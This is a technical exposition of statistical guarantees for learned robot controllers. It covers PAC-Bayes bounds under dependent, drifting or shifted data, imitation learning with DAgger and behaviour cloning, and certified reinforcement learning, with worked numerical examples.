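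Infinitely many states require a specific model. Karagulyan and Alquier work out the case in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus Gaussian noise of known variance. In this case, γ is the inverse of the long-run variance, which is simple to estimate. The estimate is probably much more accurate than they can prove. For γ = 0.5, guaranteeing an error below 10% with 99% confidence takes about 13 million observations.

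An engineer who sorts real wind into twenty strengths should also check the Markov assumption. If a rising wind tends to keep rising, the next strength depends on more than the current one, and the chain's state should include the trend as well.

### Drift

Stationarity does not hold if a lens gets dirtier from month to month. One type of bound requires neither stationarity nor independence, but it guarantees something different.

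Let μₜ be the expected cost of a controller in environment t, given everything that happened in the environments before it. The actual cost differs from μₜ by an amount whose expected value, given the past, is always zero. A sum of such differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a player's winnings in a fair game. A version of Hoeffding's inequality holds for martingales, with the same constants as for independent data, and the change from prior to posterior works as before. For any λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

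average of μ₁, …, μ_N ≤ training cost + [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ + λ/(8N).

If the best of fifty controllers collides in 80 of a thousand rooms, the limit is 0.145, the same as the union bound gave for i.i.d. rooms. This limit holds even if the engineer chose each room after seeing how the controllers did in the previous ones. Abélès and colleagues list Seldin and colleagues (2012) and Haddouche and Guedj (2023) among those who have proved PAC-Bayes bounds for data with a martingale structure.

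The martingale bound of 0.145 also holds for the fifty buildings with twenty rooms each, where the earlier limit was 0.37. It is lower because it covers only the rooms she tested, most of which were in buildings where she had already tested other rooms. The limit of 0.37 applies to a building she has never seen.

Online PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a policy that keeps changing. If the engineer retrains before every room, using only the earlier rooms, the next room is fresh data for each controller. The bound then includes no penalty for choosing the controllers, and the average expected cost of those she used is at most 0.08 + 0.048 = 0.128. If the posterior for a room also uses the result from that room, the bound includes a KL divergence from a prior, which can depend on everything earlier. For example, she can use the previous posterior as the prior, which keeps the divergence small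 when the policy changes slowly.

None of this bounds the chance of a collision in the next room. Suppose the controller had no collisions in the first 920 rooms and then collided in all of the last 80 because the lens had become opaque. The total is still 80 collisions in 1,000 rooms, and the bound on the average is still correct, but the robot will almost certainly collide in room 1,001.

To bound the expected cost in the next room, the engineer has to assume a limit on the speed of the drift. Let v be the most that any controller's expected cost can rise from one room to the next. The expected cost in the next room is then at most its average over the last N rooms plus v(N + 1)/2. A longer window reduces the statistical margin but increases this drift term, because it includes older rooms. If v is 0.00012, enough to raise a collision rate from 2% to 14% over a thousand rooms, the best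 window is about 670 rooms and the total margin is 0.12. The margin grows with the cube root of v, so drift eight times as fast doubles it. She must fix the window in advance or accept a larger margin for trying several.

### Sequences of tasks

Some drift is regular enough to learn from. In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert study a learner that faces one task after another, each with its own data distribution and training sample. A task might be a customer's site, and the sample the rooms where the robot trains at that site. The learner tries to use what it learned from earlier tasks to do better on the next one.

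They first consider tasks that come from one fixed distribution but depend on one another. One of their examples is predicting the results of chess games, where the same player appears in several games. To carry over a prior, the learner starts with a distribution over possible priors and shifts it towards those that worked well on earlier tasks. The bound limits the expected loss on the next task.

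The bound has two sets of complexity terms. The first reflects uncertainty about each task and shrinks as the samples get larger. The second reflects uncertainty about the distribution of tasks and shrinks only as the number of tasks n grows, at a rate of √(χ*/n), where χ* comes from the tasks' dependency graph. The bound is very loose when there are few tasks. With fifty independent tasks and 99% confidence, one of its terms is 0.77 even if the KL divergence is zero.

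In Pentina and Lampert's second setting, the distribution of tasks changes as well, and a prior that suited the old tasks may not suit new ones. They therefore carry over a procedure, rather than a prior, that uses data from the previous and current tasks to solve the current one. Their toy example is a classification problem in the plane that rotates by 30 degrees between tasks. Each candidate procedure rotates the old data by a fixed angle, adds them to the new data and trains a classifier on both. The old data help only if the angle is correct, and the learner can find that angle by comparing how the procedures did on earlier tasks.

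The guarantee for the next task assumes that each procedure's expected performance, given the history up to two tasks earlier, is the same at every point in the sequence. The tasks may change without limit, as long as adapting to the change never gets harder. In the dirty lens example, the assumption might hold for a weekly recalibration that uses last week's images, if about the same amount of dust settles every week. It fails once the lens is so dirty that no recalibration helps, and nobody can tell from the earlier weeks' data when that will happen.

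Neighbouring pairs of tasks overlap, so the proof treats pairs at odd and even positions separately, much like the blocking argument. After a year of weekly tasks, the part of the bound that depends on neither the posterior nor the sample sizes is 0.81. A better choice of a constant in the proof would lower it to about 0.46. That is still too large for a safety guarantee, so for now the bound is more useful for choosing among procedures than for certifying one.

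| Method | What the engineer must assume | Effective sample size | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over clusters, with Maurer's bound | Clusters are i.i.d. | Number of clusters | Expected cost in a new cluster |
| Colouring | A known dependency graph; identically distributed environments | N/χ* | Expected cost in a new environment |
| Keeping every k-th environment | Stationary; a known limit on β(k) | N/k | Expected cost in a new environment |
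| Blocking | Stationary; a known limit on β(a) | N/(2a) | Expected cost in a new environment |
| Game with delayed results | Stationary; a known limit g(d) on what the past reveals about costs | About N/d | Expected cost in a new environment |
| Markov chain bound | A stationary Markov chain; γ known or well estimated | Nγ, with larger constants | Expected cost in a new environment |
| Martingale and online bounds | Costs between 0 and 1 | N | Average expected cost over the conditions already met |
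| Martingale bound with limited drift | Expected cost rises by at most v per environment | Length of the window | Expected cost in the next environment |
| Learned prior for dependent tasks | Tasks from one distribution, with a known dependency graph | n/χ* tasks | Expected cost on a new task, using the learned prior |
| Learned transfer procedure | Each procedure works equally well at every point in the sequence | About n/4 tasks | Expected cost on the next task, using the procedure |

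## Dependence within a single run of the policy

A guarantee that treats each whole run as one data point needs many separate environments, but sometimes there is only one, such as a warehouse where the robot will work for years. Many training methods also learn from individual steps rather than whole runs.

Individual steps are harder to use as data points than whole runs, because successive states are dependent and the policy's own actions determine which states it visits. Data collected under a different policy therefore come from a different distribution.

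### How small errors grow in imitation learning

Suppose an expert drives the robot through the warehouse by remote control, and the engineer records every state and action. She then uses behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. In the states that the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the T steps of a run. If its mistakes had no effect on later states, it would make Tε mistakes per run on average.

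Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the true number can grow with the square of T. Until its first mistake, the policy is in exactly the states that the expert would have visited. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake the robot may be in a place that the expert never visited, where the training data are no help, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. With a cost between 0 and 1 per step, this gives

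cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy makes up to 10 extra mistakes per run on average, compared with 0.1 without compounding. In the worst case, every failure begins at the first step, so 10% of runs go wrong immediately and all 100 of their steps are mistakes. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the robot never recovers, the expected number is 4.9.

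The bound is smaller when the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They compare runs in which the policy drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Each time the policy drives for one more step, the expected cost rises by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up the T steps gives an extra cost of at most uTε. If a wrong turn in the warehouse takes three steps to correct, the bound is 0.3 instead of 10.

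However, ε in this formula is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and the expert's recordings do not contain those states.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record some runs by the expert and train a policy on them.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it meets.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
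4. Add these answers to the dataset and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The proof reduces imitation to online learning, the kind of repeated game that Abélès and colleagues used for mixing data. In each round the player chooses a policy, and the player's loss is that policy's average error in the states it visits. Regret is the player's average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Training on all past data is a strategy called follow-the-leader, and its regret shrinks towards zero if the loss is strongly convex. The policies' average error in their own states is then only slightly more than the best single policy's error on the whole dataset. At least one of the policies must do as well as the average, and the uTε bound applies to that one.

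The reduction also handles dependence between iterations. The engineer fixes each policy before she collects its runs, so the differences between observed and expected errors form a martingale, as they did for drifting environments. With m runs in each of N iterations and a loss between 0 and 1, sampling adds √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) to the error. Runs of 100 steps require this term to be 0.01, which takes about 92,000 runs in total at 99% confidence. Ross and colleagues expect a sharper analysis to need fewer.

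In their experiments, DAgger worked with far less data. They trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a human expert and one lap (about 1,000 data points) per iteration. With behaviour cloning, more expert laps did not reduce falls from the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 iterations of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

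In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the data did not show what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies reached these positions and were trained on the actions the expert chose there, and the best version covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. On a handwriting task, where a mistake only corrupts one input to the next prediction, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to just 85.5%.

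DAgger has practical drawbacks that the bound does not account for. The robot has to make mistakes to record the states that follow them, which may be unacceptable near people. The expert also has to label states without controlling the robot, and a driver may find it hard to say how far they would have turned the wheel. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. And if no policy in the class can imitate the expert in the new states, the error rate in the bound stays high however long the engineer keeps collecting data.

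### Is the quadratic growth inevitable?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that behaviour cloning often does better than the T² bound suggests. The older analysis bounds the error per step and multiplies it by T². The paper instead bounds the probability that the policy differs from the expert anywhere in the run.

For a finite set of deterministic policies, the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose the set contains the expert's own policy, so that at least one policy matches all n recorded runs. A policy that would differ from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction ρ of runs has a chance of at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ of matching all of them. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that matches all the recordings differs from the expert in at most

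ρ = ln(number of policies/δ)/n

of new runs. With fifty policies, 1,000 recordings and 99% confidence, this is 0.85%. The length of the run does not enter at all. Before the first difference the two are in the same states, so the probability of a difference is the same whether the expert or the policy drives. A run of 100 steps can lose at most 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 0.85.

Foster and colleagues extend this to policies that choose actions at random. They train with the logarithmic loss, which rewards a policy for giving high probability to the expert's actions and is already standard in practice. If R is the largest possible total cost of a run, the extra cost is at most

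8R · ln(2 × number of policies/δ)/n.

In the example this is 7.4, because the constants are larger. It grows in proportion to T when every step can have a cost of 1, because R is then T. It doesn't grow with T for a collision cost, which is at most 1 for the whole run.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The set of policies must contain the expert's. This fails for the kart, because a linear function of the image almost certainly cannot reproduce human steering. It also fails for Mario, where the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state. DAgger's success in these games therefore does not contradict Foster and colleagues.

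- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as most neural network policies do. With separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of the number of policies grows with T, and the quadratic growth returns. DAgger can then help, because its bound replaces R with the cost of recovering from one mistake.

- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert sometimes passes a pillar on the left and sometimes on the right, the error can shrink only as 1/√n. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows with T², even for methods that can query the expert.

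Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound under these conditions, using a problem with two states, two actions and two policies. In this problem, every method's expected reward falls short of the expert's by an amount proportional to T/n, even if the method can query the expert and every mistake is easy to correct. So DAgger can't improve on behaviour cloning in general, though it may in a particular problem. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they varied the length of the runs and rescaled the reward accordingly. As the runs got longer, the cloned policy's shortfall stayed the same for the walker and fell slightly for the game. The results for text generation were less clear, but the shortfall was mostly independent of length.

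The same argument gives a useful guarantee from recordings alone, even when no policy matches the expert perfectly. The engineer scores each recording 1 if the policy would have chosen a different action from the expert's at any step, and 0 otherwise. Each recording is one data point, and Maurer's bound applies if the recordings are i.i.d. If the best of fifty policies differs from the expert in 80 of 1,000 recordings, it will differ in at most 13% of new runs, so its collision rate is at most 13 percentage points above the expert's.

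This works best for short runs with few possible actions. A policy that errs independently with probability 0.001 at each step will differ from the expert at least once in about 10% of 100-step runs, but in about 95% of 3,000-step runs. When the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a policy will differ from the expert in nearly every run.

### A PAC-Bayes bound for reinforcement learning

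In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from rewards rather than by copying an expert. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. A common choice is γ = 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 steps ahead to about 37% of its value.

One way to handle the dependence between steps is to draw them at random from a replay buffer, a large store of past steps. *PAC-Bayesian Soft Actor-Critic Learning* (2023) does this, treats the draws as approximately i.i.d., and trains with a bound built on that assumption. Random draws break up sequences of neighbouring steps, but they cannot add information that the stored runs lack. If the robot spent all its time in one aisle, the buffer will contain no data about the others, however it is sampled.

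Zitouni and colleagues include the dependence in the bound. They assume that states and actions form a Markov chain, and measure how fast it forgets its past by its mixing time. For n runs of T steps, with rewards between 0 and r, their bound holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

true return ≥ estimated return − √( Vτ · [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln(√2/δ) ] ),

where V = r²(1 − γ²ᵀ) / (n(1 − γ²)).

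The proof starts from McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a function of independent variables strays from its mean if no single variable can change it much. Changing one reward at step h changes the average return by at most γʰ⁻¹r/n, and V is the sum of the squares of these bounds. Paulin extended McDiarmid's inequality to Markov chains by adding the factor τ. The usual PAC-Bayes step from prior to posterior then applies.

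In earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning, such as one by Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári from 2011, the amount of data required grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million when γ = 0.99. In Zitouni and colleagues' bound, it grows as 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 100 for the same γ.

The constant τ is related to the mixing time but not equal to it. If the chain's past has no effect after k steps, Paulin's definition allows τ = 4k, so τ is 4 even when the steps are independent. Zitouni and colleagues write that a value of 1 corresponds to i.i.d. data, which contradicts the definition in their appendix. They estimate the mixing time from how quickly correlations between rewards fade, check it against features of the state, and keep the largest estimate so far. An overestimate only loosens the bound, but an underestimate can invalidate it. The rewards may also not reflect all of the dependence,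 for instance when a joint slowly overheats without affecting the reward until it fails.

The table shows the margin, as a percentage of the largest possible return, with the paper's settings of 100 runs of 500 steps, γ = 0.99 and 90% confidence. It assumes that all 100 runs go into the bound. The last row ignores the steps and applies the square-root form of Maurer's bound to the 100 returns.

| Method | KL divergence of 0 | KL divergence of 100 |
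|---|---|---|
| Step-level bound, τ = 4 | 2.3% | 14% |
| Step-level bound, τ = 100 | 12% | 72% |
| Step-level bound, τ = 1,000 | 37% | above 100% |
| Whole runs | 16% | 73% |

Counting steps gives a much tighter bound than counting whole runs when the chain mixes quickly. Once τ exceeds 100 to 200, depending on the KL divergence, counting whole runs gives the tighter bound, and it doesn't require a mixing time.

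### PB-SAC

Zitouni and colleagues build the bound into an algorithm called PB-SAC. It extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a policy, the actor, together with networks that predict its return, the critics. The posterior is a Gaussian around the actor's current weights. Ordinary training continues for 20,000 steps, and then the algorithm does the following:

1. It collects 100 fresh runs with the current policy and estimates the mixing time.
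2. It adjusts the posterior on some of these runs to improve the bound.
3. It computes the certificate, a lower limit on the return, from the remaining runs.
4. It freezes the actor while the critics adapt to policies drawn from the new posterior. Without this pause, performance dropped after every update.

The algorithm also occasionally moves the prior towards the posterior. Otherwise the KL divergence would soon become too large, because the networks have more than 65,000 weights. The moving prior is valid as long as it depends only on earlier runs and the certificate uses fresh ones.

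The experiments ran four simulated legged robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) for a million steps each. PB-SAC matched or slightly exceeded SAC's returns on HalfCheetah and Ant, and remained competitive on the other two. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, it outperformed SAC and eventually also PBAC, a PAC-Bayes method designed for such tasks. Zitouni and colleagues plot the certificates but don't tabulate them. On HalfCheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and then rose with the return. When they fixed the mixing time at 1,000, the certificate remained informative.

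These results show that training with the bound need not reduce performance, but they are weaker evidence that the certificates are valid. The algorithm runs the mean policy and uses importance weights to estimate how other policies from the posterior would have done. A run gets more weight if the other policy would have been more likely to produce it. Changing one action changes the weight of the whole run, so it can change the run's contribution by much more than one reward. The proof assumes that the weighted rewards stay between 0 and r, but this assumption does not justify the limit of γʰ⁻¹r/n per step.

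Zitouni and colleagues correctly show that capping large weights makes the certificate more conservative. However, their code rescales the weights relative to one another, which can also increase them and so make the estimate too optimistic.

An engineer with a simulator can avoid these problems with a held-out test, like the one on new objects in the grasping experiment. She draws a policy from the final posterior for each fresh run and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the returns, which requires no importance weights or mixing time. If she wants a certificate after each of the 50 updates and a 90% chance that all are correct, she has to divide the 0.1 failure probability among the 50 certificates.

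Even a valid certificate covers only new runs of the same robot in the same environment, with the same physics and distribution of starting states. A heavier robot or a slippery floor would change the Markov chain, so the certificate would not cover those cases, although Zitouni and colleagues refer in their lay summary to reliable performance in "unseen situations".

### Counting runs or counting steps

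The choice depends first on what the guarantee should cover. If it should cover new environments, the engineer has to count environments. If it only needs to cover a single environment that she can restart, she can count either runs or steps.

Counting steps instead of runs helps only if the cost is an average over steps, such as the average distance from a planned path. For such a cost, the formulas above give a smaller margin for steps than for runs when τ is less than about half the length of a run. Since τ can be four times the number of steps after which the past stops mattering, runs should be at least eight times as long as that number. For a collision cost, counting steps is much worse than counting runs, because any single step can change the cost of the whole run from 0 to 1.

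| Available data | What to count | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent environments that the engineer can run again | Environments | New environments from the same distribution |
| One environment with many restarts, and a collision cost | Runs | New runs in that environment |
| One environment with many restarts, and a cost averaged over steps | Steps if runs are long compared with the mixing time, otherwise runs | New runs in that environment |
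| One long run without restarts | Steps, with a known limit on the mixing time | The average cost of another such run in that environment |
| Independent recordings of an expert | Recordings | How much worse than the expert the policy will do in similar runs |

A single long run can be enough to estimate the average cost of one fixed policy. If the run has 100,000 steps and the past stops affecting it after 100, Paulin's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.10 on the average cost per step at 99% confidence. The run provides little information about other policies, because they would have visited other states.

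Training and certification can use different units of data. The engineer can train the policy on single steps and then certify it on whole runs in other environments. Ren and colleagues similarly learned a prior from demonstrations and computed the guarantee from fresh environments.

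## Bounds for a test distribution within a stated distance

The engineer's limit of 13% applies to new rooms from the distribution that produced her training rooms. Suppose the customer's building has a different mix of rooms and she has no data from it, not even a scan. She can still get a guarantee if she assumes that the KL divergence from the training distribution to the building's is at most some number B.

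If 10% of the training rooms have a narrow doorway, B = 0.0819 allows up to about 24% of the building's rooms to have one.

### From a limit in training to a limit in the building

The derivation has two steps:

1. Maurer's bound limits the collision rate c under the training distribution. In the example, c is at most 0.13 with 99% confidence.
2. Ignore everything about each room except whether the controller collides there. Discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence, so the collision rate c′ in the building satisfies kl(c′, c) ≤ B. The limit is the largest such c′.

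For c = 0.13 and B = 0.0819, the largest collision rate q that satisfies kl(q, 0.13) ≤ B lies between 0.283, where kl is 0.0815, and 0.284, where it is 0.0824. The controller therefore collides in at most about 28% of the building's rooms. The confidence is still 99%, because the second step involves no sampling, but the guarantee now also depends on B being correct. Majumdar and colleagues calculate their final robust bounds this way.

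To train a policy, they use a formula instead. The inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which moved from the prior to the posterior in the proof of Maurer's bound, can also move from the training distribution to the test distribution:

c′ ≤ B + ln( average of e^cost under the training distribution ).

Nobody can observe that average, but (e^cost − 1)/(e − 1) is a cost between 0 and 1, so the PAC-Bayes bound applies to it. The result is

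c′ ≤ B + ln( average of e^cost in the training environments + (e − 1)·√( [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / 2N ) ).

For a collision cost, e^cost is either 1 or e, so its average under the training distribution is 1 + (e − 1)c. With c = 0.13 this is 1.223, and the first formula gives 0.0819 + 0.2016, or about 0.28 again. Donsker and Varadhan's inequality also holds if one multiplies the cost by any positive λ and divides the result by λ. The best λ always reproduces the two-step limit. Here it happens to be 0.97, close to the 1 in the formula, so the two results nearly agree. If B were 0, the formula would still give 0.20, even though the distribution had not shifted.

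A simpler version appears in recent work on image classifiers. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, treat an environment as a way of transforming images, such as a rotation, and learn a distribution over these transformations during training. Their guarantee covers every other distribution over transformations within a KL divergence of B from the learned one, and it adds √(B/2) to the ordinary bound. For the engineer this gives 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.33. (Their theorem has ln(1/δ) where the standard bound has ln(2√N/δ), and it is safer to use the standard term.)

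| B | Two-step limit | Donsker–Varadhan formula | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.0819 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 1.79 | 0.96 | above 1 | above 1 |

All three columns start from c = 0.13. The two-step limit is never worse than the others and takes a few lines of code, so there is little reason to report anything else. It becomes vacuous when B reaches ln(1/c), which is 2.04 here.

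### An experiment with two distributions of obstacles

Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on their simulated ground vehicle. All the obstacles in an environment had the same radius, drawn from a beta distribution between 0.10 and 1.10 metres. The training distribution, with parameters 0.8 and 1.25, made small obstacles more likely. The test distribution was uniform (both parameters equal to 1), so the average radius was 0.11 metres larger in testing, a difference equal to 41% of the robot's radius. Nothing else changed, so they could calculate the exact KL divergence, which is 0.0819.

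| Training environments | Robust bound for the test distribution | Estimated true cost there | Ordinary bound for the training distribution | Ordinary bound after training on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.138 |
| 5,000 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

The robust bound held in every case. The ordinary bound would have failed with 5,000 or more training environments, because its values of 0.070 and 0.066 are below the true test cost of about 0.08. With 500 or 1,000 environments, it would have held only because it was loose. If an engineer ignores a shift, adding training data can therefore tighten the ordinary bound until it falls below the true cost.

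The robust bound from 10,000 training environments is 0.185, still more than twice the true collision rate on the test distribution. More training data would not help much, because even knowing the exact collision rate on the training distribution, about 0.055, would only lower the bound to 0.17. Data from the test distribution help far more, since 500 environments from it gave a bound of 0.170.

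### What the ball contains

Most of the problems with this method come from the shape of the KL ball, the set of all test distributions within B of the training distribution.

The ball excludes any distribution that includes a kind of environment to which the training distribution gives zero probability, because the divergence is then infinite. If the engineer trained only in matt-walled rooms, no value of B covers a building with glass walls. She can fix this by adding glass rooms to the training distribution. If they make up 1% of training rooms and 10% of the building's, and nothing else differs, the divergence is 0.144. If her training limit is still 13%, the limit for the building is 34%. But training on too wide a range of environments can also make the divergence large. When she trained on a wide range of floor friction, it was 1.79, which gives the 96% limit in the last row of the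 first table.

The ball also contains many shifts that will never happen. For c = 0.13 and B = 0.0819, the worst distribution in it makes every room where the controller collides 2.2 times as common and every other room about 18% rarer. Architects don't design buildings around one controller's failures, but the bound has to allow for this shift because it uses only the rooms' frequencies.

For a collision cost, the robust method also never changes which controller has the lowest limit, because the limit in the building, c′, rises with the limit in training, c. The same is true of the formula that Majumdar and colleagues minimise, since for this cost it is an increasing function of the ordinary bound. In their experiment, policies trained on small obstacles and policies trained directly on the test distribution had nearly the same test cost, about 0.08.

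Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for classifiers and for f-divergences, a family of distances that includes the KL divergence. They also showed that a smooth substitute for the 0-or-1 loss does not solve the problem, because robust training with the substitute amounts to ordinary training with a steeper one. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without necessarily reducing its errors after a shift. They attribute the problem to both the 0-or-1 loss and the width of the ball, and propose adding assumptions about the structure of the shift.

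Such assumptions can help a lot. Suppose half the training rooms have narrow doorways, and the controller collides in 20% of those and 6% of the others, which averages to 13%. The engineer assumes that the building can change only the share of rooms with narrow doorways, not what the rooms of each kind are like. With B = 0.0819, that share can rise from 50% to about 70%, and the collision rate to 16% instead of 28%. (She would also need to allow for sampling error in the 20% and the 6%.)

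The bound also depends on how many details the description of an environment includes, because KL divergences add up over independent factors. Majumdar and colleagues gave all obstacles in an environment the same radius, so the change in radius counted once. If each of thirty obstacles had its own radius, drawn independently from the same two beta distributions, the divergence would be 2.46. A bound of 0.066 in training would then become 0.96 in testing, even if the larger obstacles hardly affected the robot. An engineer should therefore leave out of the description anything that affects neither the sensors nor the motion.

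### Distances that depend on how much a room changes

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other, so it requires a measure of distance between environments, such as centimetres of obstacle radius. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, compare objects with lengths spread evenly over 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 metres. The KL divergence between any two of these distributions is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 metre between neighbours and 2 metres between the first and the last. A Wasserstein ball around the training distribution can therefore include distributions over objects that never appeared in training.

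The price is an assumption about the cost. It must be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two environments. Every test distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ then satisfies

c′ ≤ c + Lρ.

In the obstacle experiment, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of radii is 0.11 metres. If the collision rate rises by at most 0.5 for each extra metre of radius, the limit with 10,000 training environments would be 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.121, compared with 0.185 from the KL ball. The 0.5 is illustrative, but an engineer could check such a figure by simulating the vehicle with obstacles of different sizes.

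*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* gives each controller its own L. It criticises Majumdar and colleagues' robust bound because the penalty does not depend on the policy. The penalty in the two-step limit does vary with c, but two controllers that each collide in 13% of training rooms get the same limit of 28%, even if one copes much better with large obstacles. With a separate L for each, that controller gets the lower limit, and training can favour it.

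The paper works out L for linear systems with known dynamics. It puts all the disturbances in a run into one long vector w and uses the cost ‖Mw‖, where the matrix M depends on the controller. L is then the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The paper tests the bound on a simple system with a position and a velocity, controlled for ten steps, using random disturbances of standard deviation 0.02 and ρ = 0.08. After a shift in the average disturbance, the true cost exceeded the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound at every sample size but stayed below the robust one. The robust controller also had a lower cost than the ordinary one. This is one small example with a shift chosen to lie inside the ball, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how to pick ρ. It also shows how much the two distances differ, since a shift in the average of 0.08 corresponds to a KL divergence of 8, which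 would make a KL bound useless for almost any collision rate.

### Collisions are not smooth

The collision rate may vary smoothly with the size of the obstacles, because it averages over their positions. But in a single room, moving a chair by a millimetre can turn a crossing without a collision into one with a collision, so if the positions of obstacles can shift too, no finite Lipschitz constant L exists.

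Even so, *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) shows how to compute the worst failure probability in a Wasserstein ball. The worst distribution comes from taking the rooms closest to causing a collision and changing each until it just causes one, stopping when the average change over all rooms reaches ρ. Suppose the engineer knows each room's safety margin, the smallest movement of the furniture that would make her controller collide, and that the margins in the 920 rooms without a collision are spread evenly between 0 and 50 centimetres. An average movement of 1 centimetre can then cause collisions in another 192 rooms, which raises the rate from 8% to 27%. A quarter of that movement would still cause half the increase, because the rooms with the smallest margins are changed first.

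This calculation covers only the thousand rooms she has seen. For a guarantee, she can replace the collision cost with a continuous cost that is never lower. It is 1 for a collision and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 10 centimetres, so L is 0.1 per centimetre. Its training average is 0.172. Maurer's bound raises this to 0.237, and an average movement of 1 centimetre adds 0.1, which limits the collision rate to about 34%. She has to fix the 10 centimetres in advance. The hard part is finding the margins, because a search that misses the most dangerous small change will overstate the margin and invalidate the limit.

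### Keeping the shifts realistic

A Wasserstein ball rules out large changes to many rooms, but small changes can be unrealistic too. For example, if the distance between images is measured pixel by pixel, the ball will contain images that no camera would take.

Ren and Majumdar therefore measure distance between compressed descriptions of environments. Their method, DRAGEN, trains one network to compress each environment into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it, and a second to predict the policy's cost from that list. They limit the predictor's Lipschitz constant, so that environments with very different predicted costs must lie far apart. DRAGEN then changes the lists to raise the predicted cost, with a penalty for distance from the original lists. It turns the changed lists back into environments, adds them to the dataset and retrains the policy.

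In one task, the policy has to swing a pendulum upright using images of a handwritten digit from a camera on the pendulum. When the test digits came from a different dataset, the version without the Lipschitz limit did worse on all seven digits, so smoothness seems to matter in practice as well as in theory. In another task, a real robot arm had to grasp 40 household objects. Three policies trained with DRAGEN succeeded on 95% to 97.5% of them, compared with 90% for training on randomly generated shapes and 82.5% to 85% for training without extra objects.

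These success rates are not guarantees. Ren and Majumdar replace the true cost, which is not continuous, with a predicted cost, and their robust bound applies only to the predicted cost. If the predictor is wrong about a new kind of object, the bound does not guarantee anything about the arm's success.

### Choosing the size of the ball

Majumdar and colleagues could calculate B because they had defined both distributions. The engineer has no formula for the distribution of rooms in her simulator, let alone in the building. She can't get B from the training data either, because they contain no information about where the robot will go next.

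Even scans of the building would not give her an upper limit on the KL divergence without further assumptions. If one room in 10,000 is of a kind that the training distribution rules out, the divergence is infinite, and 200 scans would almost certainly miss such a room. These rare rooms affect the Wasserstein distance less, because they add at most one ten-thousandth of the largest possible distance between two rooms. But Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, note that when d numbers describe each data point, with d above 2, the error in estimating the Wasserstein distance from n samples typically shrinks as n^(−1/d). For d = 20, halving the error takes about a million times as much data.

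Many robust methods centre the ball at the observed sample instead of the distribution behind it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that a KL ball centred this way may never contain the true distribution of a continuous quantity. For example, a sample of a thousand radii gives zero probability to every other radius. The two-step bound avoids this problem by using Maurer's bound to get from the sample to the training distribution.

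Several papers suggest ways of choosing the radius. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) calculates the radius and feature weights from estimates of how likely each feature is to shift. It reports good performance even when these estimates are imprecise, which supports using the method for training but does not make the radius a valid limit on the shift. *Robust Validation* (2020) estimates plausible amounts of shift from data and describes its method as "well-motivated, but still heuristic".

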